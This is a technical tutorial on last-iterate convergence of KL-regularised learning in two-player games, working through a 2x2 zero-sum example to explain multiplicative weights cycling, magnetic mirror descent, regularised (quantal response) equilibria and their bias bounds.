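# Last-iterate convergence of KL-regularised learning in multi-agent games

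## Games, policies and what it means for the last policy to converge

In a multi-agent game, several learners adjust their policies at the same time, each responding to what the others currently do. Learning converges in the last iterate if the learners' current policies approach an equilibrium of the game as the updates continue. Much of the classical theory gives only the weaker guarantee that the average of all the policies so far approaches an equilibrium. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) recount in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* that learning in games has helped to produce strong programs for poker, Stratego and Diplomacy, and that researchers also use it to align language models. One way to make the last policy converge is to penalise each learner for moving away from a reference policy, measuring the distance by KL divergence. Proofs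 about this method need only a few definitions, which a game with two actions per player can illustrate.

### A matrix game and its equilibrium

In a matrix game two players each pick one action from a finite list, neither seeing the other's choice, and a table fixes the payoffs. The game is zero-sum if the column player loses exactly what the row player wins, so that one matrix A of row payoffs describes it completely. The running example has

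A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]].

If both players choose their first action, the row player wins 2. If both choose their second, the row player wins 1. If their choices differ, the row player loses 1.

A policy (or strategy) gives the probability of each action. The policies over n actions form a simplex, the set of vectors of n non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The simplex is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. Its corners are the policies that put all the probability on one action. A policy in the interior, with positive probability on every action, is "fully mixed". We write x for the row player's policy, y for the column player's and z = (x, y) for the pair. When each player has two actions, the first-action probabilities x₁ and y₁ determine both policies, so z can be represented as a point in a square.

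The row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy = 5x₁y₁ − 2x₁ − 2y₁ + 1. Against y, the first action earns 3y₁ − 1 and the second earns 1 − 2y₁, so the first is better by 5y₁ − 2. For the column player, the second action is better by 5x₁ − 2. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Suppose y₁ were above 2/5 at an equilibrium. The row player would then always play the first action, so the column player would always play the second, making y₁ = 0, a contradiction. The other cases fail in the same way, so the only equilibrium is x₁ = y₁ = 2/5, where the row player earns 1/5 with either action. At any fully mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game, all of a player's actions earn the same. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove this standard fact in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, and the calculation of cycling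 below relies on it.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium in terms of payoffs. It is the total that the players could gain by each switching alone to a best response:

exploitability(x, y) = max over x′ of x′ᵀAy − min over y′ of xᵀAy′.

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly at Nash equilibria. Papers on zero-sum games also call it the duality gap or total gap. When both players of the running game choose uniformly at random, the row player earns 1/4. The row player could raise this to 1/2 by switching to the first action, or the column player could instead cut it to 0 by switching to the second action, so the exploitability is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

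### Distances between policies

Convergence proofs usually track a distance between policies and translate it into exploitability afterwards. The KL divergence of p from q is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The KL divergence between policies p and q is zero only when p = q, and it is not symmetric. From the equilibrium policy (2/5, 3/5) to the pure policy (1, 0) it is infinite, because the pure policy never plays the second action, which the equilibrium policy plays with probability 3/5. In the opposite direction it is log 2.5, about 0.92. For two players, the divergence between pairs of policies is the sum of the two players' divergences.

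KL belongs to a family. Take any convex, differentiable function ψ. Its Bregman divergence is

B(p; q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ⟨∇ψ(q), p − q⟩,

the gap at p between ψ and its tangent plane drawn at q. The negative entropy ψ(p) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ yields KL on the simplex, while half the squared Euclidean length yields half the squared Euclidean distance. Many of the arguments work for the whole family, which is why papers often state them for a general ψ.

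A small KL distance guarantees a small exploitability. Lazarsfeld and colleagues derive the bound exploitability(z) ≤ 2a·√KL(z*‖z), where z* is an equilibrium and a is the largest absolute entry of A. In the running game a = 2, so the bound is 4√KL(z*‖z). The converse does not hold, so a convergence rate in exploitability does not automatically give one in KL.

### The payoff-gradient field

Define F(z) as the list of every player's payoff gradient with the sign reversed, so that each player improves by moving against F. In a zero-sum matrix game

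F(z) = (−Ay, Aᵀx),

which in the running game is (1 − 3y₁, 2y₁ − 1) for the row player and (3x₁ − 1, 1 − 2x₁) for the column player. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, use this sign. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, keep the payoff gradients as they are, which turns round the monotonicity inequality below. It pays to check the convention before comparing two proofs.

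When each player's payoff is concave in that player's own policy, z* is a Nash equilibrium if and only if it satisfies the variational inequality ⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z, as Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games*. Most of the theory relies on two further conditions on F.

- F is monotone if ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and z′. It is strongly monotone if the left side is at least μ‖z − z′‖² for some μ > 0.
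- F is L-Lipschitz (some papers say L-smooth) if ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖∗ ≤ L‖z − z′‖, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the norm on policies.

A game is monotone if its F is monotone. Zero-sum matrix games satisfy the inequality with equality, because the change in the row player's gradient, multiplied by the change in x, cancels the matching term for the column player. They are therefore monotone but never strongly monotone. A strongly monotone game has at most one equilibrium, and a gradient step of suitable size shrinks the distance to it. Adding the KL penalty makes a zero-sum matrix game strongly monotone.

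For the Lipschitz constant L, we measure a change in one player's policy by the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities, and a change in payoffs by the largest absolute change in any single payoff. We combine the two players' changes by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. L can then be the largest absolute entry of A, which is 2 in the running game.

### Why plain learning circles outwards

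Multiplicative weights is the standard learning rule without a penalty. Each player multiplies the probability of every action by exp(η × that action's current payoff), where η > 0 is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Mirror descent is a gradient step with distance from the current policy measured by a chosen divergence, and multiplicative weights is the case where that divergence is KL.

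Let D(z) = KL(z*‖z), with z* a fully mixed equilibrium. Putting the update into the definition of KL gives the exact change in one step:

D(zₜ₊₁) − D(zₜ) = η⟨F(zₜ), z* − zₜ⟩ + Rₜ.

The first term on the right is the gradient term, which measures how far the payoffs push the players towards z*. It is zero, so the payoffs push the players sideways, never towards z*. Because the monotonicity inequality holds with equality, we can replace F(zₜ) with F(z*) in this term. At z*, all of a player's actions earn the same, so shifting probability between them does not change the player's payoff.

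What remains is Rₜ, which comes from the rescaling. The row player's share is

log Σᵢ xᵢ exp(η(gᵢ − ḡ)),

where gᵢ is the payoff of action i and ḡ is the mean payoff under x. The column player's share has the same form. By Jensen's inequality neither share is negative, and for small η their sum is close to η²/2 times the variance of the payoffs across actions. In the running game that variance is

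x₁(1 − x₁)(5y₁ − 2)² + y₁(1 − y₁)(5x₁ − 2)²,

which is positive everywhere in the interior except at the equilibrium. So D rises at every step. Starting from uniform policies with η = 0.5, the run goes as follows.

| Step | x₁ | y₁ | KL distance from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.040 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.454 | 0.184 | 0.133 | 0.54 |
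| 7 | 0.137 | 0.275 | 0.246 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.170 | 0.760 | 0.440 | 1.77 |
| 13 | 0.833 | 0.797 | 0.850 | 2.06 |
| Average of steps 0–12 | 0.358 | 0.450 | 0.009 | 0.27 |

After 13 steps the policies have circled the equilibrium once, and their KL distance from it is about twenty times what it was at the start. Exploitability fell at the first step while the KL distance rose, so a short run can look like progress by one measure but not by the other.

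A smaller step slows the drift but does not stop it. Close to the equilibrium of this game, D grows by a factor of about 1 + 1.44η² per step. At η = 0.1, a circuit takes about 53 steps and slightly more than doubles D. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, bounded the increase in D above and below by multiples of a variance, and used this to show that play approaches the boundary of the simplex from any fully mixed start other than an equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion and extended it to decreasing step sizes.

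The growth vanishes only in continuous time. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that the distance then stays constant and almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result covers a broad class of regularisers, including the entropy used in multiplicative weights. These regularisers control how sharply a learner reacts to accumulated payoffs. Unlike a penalty towards a reference policy, they do not change the game's payoffs or F. "Regularised learning" in a title can refer to either kind of regularisation.

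### Why the average converges all the same

The bottom row of the table lies much nearer the equilibrium than the last policy does. In this game one can see why directly. Each step adds η(5y₁ − 2) to the row player's log-odds, log(x₁/(1 − x₁)). Summing over T steps gives

average of y₁ − 2/5 = (total change in the row player's log-odds) / (5ηT).

Circling keeps the numerator small while T grows. Over the 13 steps, the log-odds rose from 0 to 1.61, so the average of y₁ is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45.

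The general argument uses regret, the difference between what a player would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight and what they did earn. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that in two-player zero-sum games, and in networks of them, the exploitability of the average policies equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by T. Multiplicative weights with η near 1/√T has regret of order √T, so the exploitability of the average falls like 1/√T. Cheung points out that if the step size stays constant as T grows, the standard analysis leaves an error proportional to it. Bailey and Piliouras (2019) removed that error for gradient descent in games with two actions per player. They show in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that regret is of order √T for any fixed step size and that the average converges exactly.

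The proof does not rely on how the policies move from day to day. Policies with low regret can converge, cycle or drift to the boundary, so a regret bound alone is no evidence about the last policy.

### Why the last policy matters in practice

In a matrix game, averaging policies takes one running sum per action. With neural networks it is much harder. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so averaging the weights of a thousand networks does not produce the average of their policies. Playing the true average requires either keeping all thousand networks and drawing one at random for each game, or training another network to imitate the mixture. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) gives this difficulty as part of the reason for the recent interest in last-iterate methods. Early policies, which are often poor, also stay in the average for a long time.

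A separate problem arises when a system learns while in use, because its users interact with the current policy and never with the average. In the table, an opponent who meets the players at step 13 does not benefit from the good average of the earlier steps.

The last policy can converge more slowly than the average policy. Fiegel and colleagues prove that when players see only the payoffs of the actions they sampled, and not the opponent's actions, no method of independent learners can guarantee a last-iterate rate better than order T^(−1/4), measured by root-mean-square exploitability, whereas average policies achieve T^(−1/2).

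### Average, best and last iterate

Four claims in the literature all go by the name of convergence. Write z₁, …, z_T for the policies actually played.

- Average iterate: the exploitability of the average policy tends to zero.
- Best iterate: the smallest exploitability among z₁, …, z_T tends to zero.
- Last iterate, to a set: the distance from z_T to the set of equilibria tends to zero, where the distance to a set is the smallest distance to any of its members.
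- Last iterate, to a point: z_T tends to one particular equilibrium.

Best-iterate convergence means that at least one policy produced during learning is good, but it doesn't identify which one. In the run above, the best policy is the one at step 1, and every later policy is worse. Finding the best iterate requires computing exploitability throughout the run, which in a large game means repeatedly solving for best responses.

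The gap between the best and last iterates also appears in algorithms that do converge. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the most recent payoffs twice, and its last iterate converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. The speed depends on the game, however, and no single rate holds for the last iterate in all games, even with two actions per player. For two-action games with a fully mixed equilibrium, Cai, Farina and colleagues proved a best-iterate rate of order T^(−1/6) that holds uniformly. Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved it to T^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. They also showed that the guarantee holds for exploitability but not for KL distance, since for every horizon T ≥ 2 there is a two-action game in which all policies up to time T stay at a KL distance of at least 1/9 from the equilibrium. A claim about a rate therefore needs to specify the iterate, the measure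 of distance, and whether the constants depend on the game.

It also matters whether the bound holds at every time T or only at a horizon fixed in advance. Cai, Luo and colleagues describe a trivial way to satisfy the weaker version, which is to run any low-regret method for T − 1 steps and play its average at step T. Their own method satisfies the stronger version by having a second process play the averages of a first learning process at each step. This gives last-iterate convergence in matrix games, but it still requires averaging, which is awkward for neural networks.

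Convergence to the set of equilibria differs from convergence to a point only when a game has several equilibria. If the row player of the running game also has an exact copy of the first action, any split of the probability 2/5 between the original and the copy is an equilibrium policy, so the equilibria form a line segment. A learner could shift probability back and forth between the two actions forever while exploitability stays at zero. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) makes the general point that vanishing exploitability brings the policies to the equilibrium set but does not guarantee that they converge to a point.

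Policies can approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. In fictitious play each player responds optimally to the opponent's past frequencies of play, and in zero-sum games those frequencies approach the equilibrium set. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) considers games without strictly dominated actions in which one player's equilibrium policies are all fully mixed and fill a region of positive volume. It proves that this player's frequencies never settle on a single equilibrium if they start outside that region. For other methods, a separate argument can show that the policies do settle on one equilibrium, as *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) does for a rule that chooses actions according to accumulated regret. In monotone games with a KL penalty of fixed positive weight, the question of which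 equilibrium the policies settle on does not arise, because the penalised game has only one. The question returns once the penalty shrinks or the reference policy moves, and the target is again the full set of equilibria of the original game.

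## Choosing the penalty: the update rule and the equilibrium it leads to

Penalising a policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy pulls it back toward the reference, and this pull can outweigh the outward drift of multiplicative weights. The penalty also changes where learning stops, so choosing one requires knowing both the update rule it produces and the equilibrium that rule approaches.

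### Magnetic mirror descent

Each player starts from its current policy π and computes q, the payoff of each of its actions against the other players' current policies. In a zero-sum matrix game, q is Ay for the row player and −Aᵀx for the column player. The player then switches to the policy p that maximises

⟨p, q⟩ − α KL(p‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(p‖π),

where ρ is the reference policy, α > 0 the penalty weight and η > 0 the step size. Sokota and colleagues call this rule magnetic mirror descent (MMD) and call ρ the magnet. The penalty towards ρ stays in force throughout learning. The penalty towards π only limits the length of a single step, and it vanishes once the policy stops changing.

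The maximiser has a closed form. Expanding the two divergences turns the objective into

⟨p, h⟩ − τ Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, with h = q + α log ρ + (1/η) log π and τ = α + 1/η.

Let p* be the policy proportional to exp(h/τ), and let Z be the sum that normalises it. Then log p*ᵢ = hᵢ/τ − log Z, and substituting this into KL(p‖p*) shows that the objective equals

τ log Z − τ KL(p‖p*).

Only the second term depends on p, and it is zero at p = p* and negative everywhere else. So p* is the only maximiser. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses the same identity to find the equilibrium policies of a KL-penalised game between a leader and a follower, and to prove that they are unique. Putting h and τ back in gives the MMD update:

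π_next ∝ [π · ρ^(αη) · exp(ηq)]^(1/(1+αη)),

where the products and powers apply to each action separately. At α = 0 this is multiplicative weights.

A second way of writing the update shows more clearly what it does. Let b be the regularised best response, the policy proportional to ρ · exp(q/α), which maximises ⟨p, q⟩ − α KL(p‖ρ) with no limit on the step. Then

π_next ∝ π^(1−w) · b^w, with w = αη/(1+αη).

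The player moves a fraction w of the way, in log-probabilities, from its current policy to its regularised best response. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) describes its update as this kind of interpolation, but it writes η for 1/α and γ for the step size, so the formulas look different until one matches the exponents.

### Two updates by hand

With two actions, the log-odds of the first action describe a policy completely. A uniform reference has log-odds of zero, so in the running game the update becomes

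new row log-odds = (old row log-odds + η(5y₁ − 2)) / (1 + αη),

new column log-odds = (old column log-odds + η(2 − 5x₁)) / (1 + αη).

With α = 1 and η = 1/4, both players start at the uniform policy. The row player's log-odds become (0 + 0.25 × 0.5)/1.25 = 0.1, so x₁ = 0.525. The column player's become (0 − 0.25 × 0.5)/1.25 = −0.1, so y₁ = 0.475. In the second step, the payoff differences are 5 × 0.475 − 2 = 0.375 and 2 − 5 × 0.525 = −0.625. The new log-odds are (0.1 + 0.094)/1.25 = 0.155 and (−0.1 − 0.156)/1.25 = −0.205, so x₁ = 0.539 and y₁ = 0.449.

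| Step | x₁ | y₁ | KL distance from the regularised equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0242 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.0170 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.449 | 0.0119 | 0.424 |
| Limit | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0 | 0.195 |

The row player moves away from its final value of 0.489 in both steps, but the sum of the players' distances falls by about 30% each time. A proof that required each player's distance to shrink at every step would therefore fail on this run. The standard proofs use the sum instead.

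The step size η has no effect on the limit, but it affects whether the players reach it. As η grows, w tends to 1 and both players jump straight to their regularised best responses. At α = 1, two such jumps multiply a small deviation from the equilibrium by about −1.49, so the players move away from it. Repeatedly substituting best responses therefore fails to find the equilibrium in this game, although it exists and is unique.

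### Which other rules are the same

Many papers add the penalty to the payoffs and then run ordinary mirror descent. Each action earns q(a) − α log(π(a)/ρ(a)), and the average of this quantity under π is the expected payoff minus α KL(π‖ρ). A mirror descent step of size s on these payoffs gives

π_next ∝ π^(1−αs) · ρ^(αs) · exp(sq).

This is the MMD update if s = η/(1+αη). Sokota and colleagues prove the equivalence for Bregman divergences in general. Every MMD step size η has an equivalent mirror descent step size s, but the reverse is true only when s is smaller than 1/α, because η/(1+αη) is always below that value. A mirror descent step longer than 1/α raises the current policy to a negative power, which MMD doesn't do for any η.

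The two forms lead to different proofs even where they coincide. The penalty's gradient contains log π, which is unbounded near the edge of the simplex, so the penalised game has no finite Lipschitz constant and a standard mirror descent theorem does not apply. MMD maximises the penalty exactly, so its proof needs a Lipschitz constant only for the payoffs.

Regularised Nash dynamics (RNaD), a method for large games, also places the penalty in the rewards. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) points out that RNaD keeps the game zero-sum by giving each player what the opponent loses through its penalty. In a matrix game, the opponent's penalty does not depend on a player's own action, so adding it to that player's reward does not change the player's gradient, and the two placements give the same step. In a game with many states, a player's action affects which penalties both players incur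 later, so the two placements are no longer equivalent.

Follow-the-regularised-leader is a family of rules in which a player chooses the policy that would have done best against all past payoffs, minus a regulariser such as negative entropy. If the past payoffs are the penalised ones above, q(a) − α log(π(a)/ρ(a)) evaluated at each past policy, the result is mirror descent from a uniform start, and hence MMD. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, instead keep each past penalty as a full function of the policy. Their algorithm is piKL-hedge, where hedge is another name for multiplicative weights. Its policy after t rounds is

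π ∝ exp[(η(q₁ + … + q_t) + tαη log ρ) / (1 + tαη)].

For large t this is close to ρ · exp(average payoff/α), a regularised best response to the average of all payoffs so far. Rewriting the formula as a recursion shows that piKL-hedge is MMD with the step size η/(1 + (t−1)αη), which shrinks roughly like 1/(αt). MMD with a constant step size gives old payoffs much less weight. At α = 1 and η = 1/4, a payoff from ten steps ago has about a tenth of the weight of the latest one.

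How a rule stores the past also matters in large games. Sokota and colleagues note that friction follow-the-regularised-leader, an earlier method with a penalty, has to estimate a sum that can grow without limit, whereas MMD needs only bounded quantities. In Leduc poker, a six-card poker game, they report that MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations. The best published result for the earlier method took 200,000 iterations.

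### Measuring distance in parameters

Replacing KL by half the squared Euclidean distance gives a different algorithm. For a parameter vector θ, a loss ℓ and reference parameters ζ, the update is

θ_next = [θ + αηζ − η∇ℓ(θ)] / (1 + αη).

The formula resembles MMD in log-probabilities, but its fixed point solves a different problem. We can see this in the running game by applying the Euclidean penalty either to the probabilities or to the logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities that a neural network outputs. All rows use α = 1 and a uniform reference. The second column gives the approximate penalty, divided by α, for shifting a probability from 1/2 to 1/2 + δ.

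| Distance measured by | Cost of a small shift δ | Regularised equilibrium (x₁, y₁) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 2δ² | (0.489, 0.391) | 0.20 |
| Euclidean, on probabilities | δ² | (0.448, 0.379) | 0.14 |
| Euclidean, on logits | 4δ² | (0.518, 0.428) | 0.32 |

Most of the difference comes from scale, because the same α is a stronger penalty in one geometry than in another. A value of α tuned for one update rule therefore does not carry over to another.

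Under the Euclidean rule on logits, the gradient with respect to an action's logit is π(a) times the amount by which q(a) exceeds the average payoff, so the logit of a very unlikely action hardly changes even when that action has become the best one. In the MMD update, by contrast, payoffs change the log-odds by an amount that does not depend on the current probabilities. Sokota and colleagues tested the Euclidean rule in Leduc poker, where it also converged, though perhaps more slowly.

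### The two directions of KL

MMD penalises KL(p‖ρ), with the new policy in first place. Some algorithms use KL(ρ‖p), and the two penalties lead to different policies. For KL(p‖ρ), the regularised best response is ρ(a) · exp(q(a)/α) up to normalisation, so the probability of a bad action falls exponentially with its disadvantage. For KL(ρ‖p), setting the derivative to zero gives

p(a) = α ρ(a) / (c − q(a)),

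with the constant c chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. Here the probability falls only in inverse proportion to the disadvantage. Suppose there are two actions, a uniform reference and a payoff gap of 5α. The worse action then gets a probability of 0.7% under KL(p‖ρ) and 9% under KL(ρ‖p). For small gaps the two directions nearly agree. In the running game at α = 1, switching direction moves the regularised equilibrium only from (0.489, 0.391) to (0.490, 0.392).

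The two directions also differ when an action has zero probability. KL(p‖ρ) is infinite if p plays an action that ρ never plays. KL(ρ‖p) can be finite in that case, but it is infinite if p never plays an action that ρ does play.

Jacob and colleagues use both KL(ρ‖p) and KL(p‖ρ). They cite earlier work showing that Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind many chess and Go programs, approximately solves a problem penalised by KL(ρ‖p). For piKL-hedge they chose KL(p‖ρ) because it made the analysis and implementation easier, and they found that the exact form of the penalty was not critical for their purposes.

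The same choice arises for the term that limits the step. One version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, penalises KL(π‖p), from the current policy π to the new policy p, while MMD penalises KL(p‖π). Sokota and colleagues cite experiments on simulated robots in which the two performed similarly. But a convergence proof written for KL(p‖π) does not cover an implementation that uses KL(π‖p). The derivation above merged the two penalties because both had p first, and the usual distance argument relies on the same order.

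### A fixed point is a regularised equilibrium

Suppose the policies stop changing, so that π_next = π, and suppose every action has positive probability. Raising both sides of the update to the power 1 + αη and cancelling π leaves π^(αη) ∝ ρ^(αη) · exp(ηq), or

π ∝ ρ · exp(q/α).

The step size no longer appears. Each player's policy is its regularised best response to the others' policies, which is the definition of a regularised equilibrium. The same steps in reverse show that every regularised equilibrium is a fixed point.

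The condition on positive probabilities matters because an action with probability zero stays at zero under the update, whatever its payoff. Every pair of pure policies is therefore a fixed point of the formula, but none is a regularised equilibrium when the reference is fully mixed. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) accordingly requires a starting policy with full support when negative entropy defines the distance. The probabilities then remain positive at every finite step, although in a computer a very small probability can round to zero and stay there.

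With a uniform reference, the KL penalty equals a constant minus the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, so penalising KL is the same as rewarding entropy. The regularised equilibrium is then the logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. They started from imperfect knowledge of the payoffs and, as *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) recounts, added random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the payoffs. If a player sees each payoff q(a) plus α times an independent Gumbel draw and picks the largest total, the chance of picking a is proportional to exp(q(a)/α). The player still makes mistakes, but the more payoff a mistake loses, the rarer it is. This is why *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends QRE for modelling people whose behaviour departs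 from Nash equilibrium.

Taking logarithms turns the equilibrium condition into equations that one can solve. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) writes them for a general matrix game: the payoff difference between two actions equals α times the log of the ratio of their probabilities. For the running game they are

5y₁ − 2 = α log(x₁/(1 − x₁)) and 2 − 5x₁ = α log(y₁/(1 − y₁)).

Doubling both α and all the payoffs leaves the solution unchanged. A value such as α = 0.1 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the payoffs.

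### Existence and uniqueness

Every finite matrix game has a regularised equilibrium, whatever the number of players and whether or not the game is zero-sum. If each player's reference is fully mixed, the map from a joint policy to the players' regularised best responses is continuous. It sends the set of joint policies into itself, and that set is closed, bounded and convex. Brouwer's theorem therefore gives a fixed point, which is a regularised equilibrium.

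Uniqueness needs monotonicity. Let G be the payoff-gradient field of the penalised game, which is F plus α log(π/ρ) for each player, up to constants that cancel below. For two fully mixed joint policies z and z′,

⟨G(z) − G(z′), z − z′⟩ = ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ + α[KL(z‖z′) + KL(z′‖z)].

The reference policy cancels because it is the same in G(z) and G(z′). The first term on the right is never negative in a monotone game, and it is zero in a two-player zero-sum matrix game. By Pinsker's inequality, KL(p‖p′) is at least half the square of the summed absolute differences between p and p′. Applying this bound to both divergences and both players shows that the whole expression is at least α‖z − z′‖², in the norm introduced with the Lipschitz constant. The penalised game is therefore strongly monotone with constant α.

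*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) does this calculation for two-player zero-sum games and obtains α/2. The constant looks different only because the paper adds the two players' distances before squaring. Factors of two like this are a common reason that step-size limits in different papers seem to conflict.

Suppose z* and z′ are both regularised equilibria. Each satisfies the variational inequality for G, so ⟨G(z*), z′ − z*⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨G(z′), z* − z′⟩ ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities gives ⟨G(z*) − G(z′), z* − z′⟩ ≤ 0. By strong monotonicity, the left-hand side is also at least α‖z* − z′‖², so z* = z′.

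The penalised game has a unique equilibrium even when the original game has many. When the running game has a copied action, the penalty selects one split of probability between the action and its copy. Both earn the same payoff, so their probabilities have the same ratio as in the reference. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) relies on the same contrast in networks of players whose payoffs sum to zero, which can have many Nash equilibria but have exactly one QRE for each α > 0.

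Without monotonicity, a game can have more than one regularised equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose one of two actions, and each receives 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, with uniform references. For α of at least 1/2, the only regularised equilibrium is uniform play. At α = 1/4 there are three equilibria, in which both players choose the first action with probability 0.02, 0.50 or 0.98. A strong enough penalty can restore uniqueness in such a game, but it does so by holding the players close to the reference.

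### How far the regularised equilibrium is from Nash

At a regularised equilibrium no player can raise its penalised payoff by switching from πᵢ to another policy p. The unpenalised payoff can still rise, but only by as much as the penalty does:

gain from p ≤ α[KL(p‖ρᵢ) − KL(πᵢ‖ρᵢ)] ≤ α KL(p‖ρᵢ) ≤ α log(1/smallest probability in ρᵢ).

The second inequality drops a term that is never negative. The last one holds because KL(p‖ρᵢ) is the average of −log ρᵢ(a) under p, minus the entropy of p. Summing over players gives the bias bound:

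exploitability ≤ α Σᵢ log(1/smallest probability in ρᵢ).

The proof uses neither monotonicity nor the zero-sum property. Jacob and colleagues prove the same bound on each player's gain for two-player zero-sum games and apply it to the limit of piKL-hedge's average policies. They quote the larger of the two players' bounds because they define an approximate equilibrium by the largest individual gain. Exploitability is the sum of the players' gains, so it is bounded by the sum of their bounds.

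For a uniform reference over n actions, each player contributes α log n to the bound. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) extends this case to policies that have not yet reached the regularised equilibrium. It increases each player's bound by √2 times the length of the penalised payoff gradient, after projecting the gradient onto the directions that keep the probabilities summing to 1. This is useful in practice because a run always stops before it reaches the equilibrium, and one can compute the extra term without knowing the equilibrium.

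Solving the log-ratio equations for the running game at several penalty weights shows how loose the bound is.

| α | Regularised equilibrium (x₁, y₁) | Exploitability | Bias bound, 2α log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.511, 0.486) | 0.480 | 13.9 |
| 1 | (0.489, 0.391) | 0.195 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | (0.409, 0.393) | 0.032 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | (0.401, 0.399) | 0.0032 | 0.0139 |

The exploitability falls in proportion to α once α is small, as the bound suggests, but it is about four times smaller than the bound. The identity used to derive the update explains the gap. At a regularised equilibrium the exploitability is exactly

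α Σᵢ [maxₐ log(πᵢ(a)/ρᵢ(a)) − KL(πᵢ‖ρᵢ)].

The first term in the brackets is large only if the equilibrium raises some action far above its reference probability. In the running game the players raise their second action from 0.5 to about 0.6, so the term is small. The bound replaces this term with its largest possible value, log(1/smallest probability in ρᵢ), and drops the KL term. No equilibrium makes both steps exact, because the first term reaches that value only if the player puts all its probability on the action that the reference plays least, and the KL term is then equally large and cancels it. If the reference is a Nash equilibrium, the regularised equilibrium equals the reference, so every term in the exact formula is zero and the bias disappears.

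For large α, the bound can exceed the highest possible exploitability, and then it gives no information. Sokota and colleagues tested MMD on matrix games taken from the board game Diplomacy, some with 50 actions per player, and scaled the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Exploitability in such a zero-sum game cannot exceed 1. With 50 actions per player, the bound is 2α log 50, or about 7.8α, so it is informative only for α below about 0.13.

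### References that neglect or exclude an action

A poor reference for one player can do much more harm than a uniform one, and the resulting error can appear in the opponent's policy. If α stays at 0.1 and the column player's reference stays uniform, but the row player's reference plays the first action with probability 0.01, the regularised equilibrium moves to (0.401, 0.484) and the exploitability rises from 0.03 to 0.25. The row player's policy hardly changes. The column player's policy shifts instead, because the row player will mix its actions only if the first one earns enough extra payoff to offset the penalty.

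If the reference gives an action probability zero, any policy that plays the action has an infinite penalty, so the player never uses it. The regularised equilibrium is an equilibrium of a smaller game without that action, and the bias bound is infinite. Lowering α does not help. Suppose the row player's reference in the running game always plays the second action. The row player must do the same, so the column player favours its first action, with probability 0.88 at α = 1 and almost 1 at α = 0.1. The exploitability rises from 2.64 to 3.00 as the penalty shrinks, because the column player exploits the restricted opponent more fully.

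Mixing a little uniform play into the reference removes the problem with only a modest drawback. If a fraction ε of the reference is uniform over n actions, every action has probability at least ε/n, and the player's term in the bound is at most α log(n/ε). For two actions and ε = 0.01, that is 5.3α. Removing actions before learning starts has the same effect as giving them zero probability in the reference, and mixing cannot fix it. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues consider at most 30 of the most likely actions for each player, sampled from a network that imitates people, so their guarantee covers only the game restricted to those actions.

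### When the regularised equilibrium is the goal

Jacob and colleagues wanted programs that play well and also play like people. They trained a policy to imitate human games and used it as the reference, which they call the anchor. Staying near the anchor was part of the aim, so they had no reason to remove the bias.

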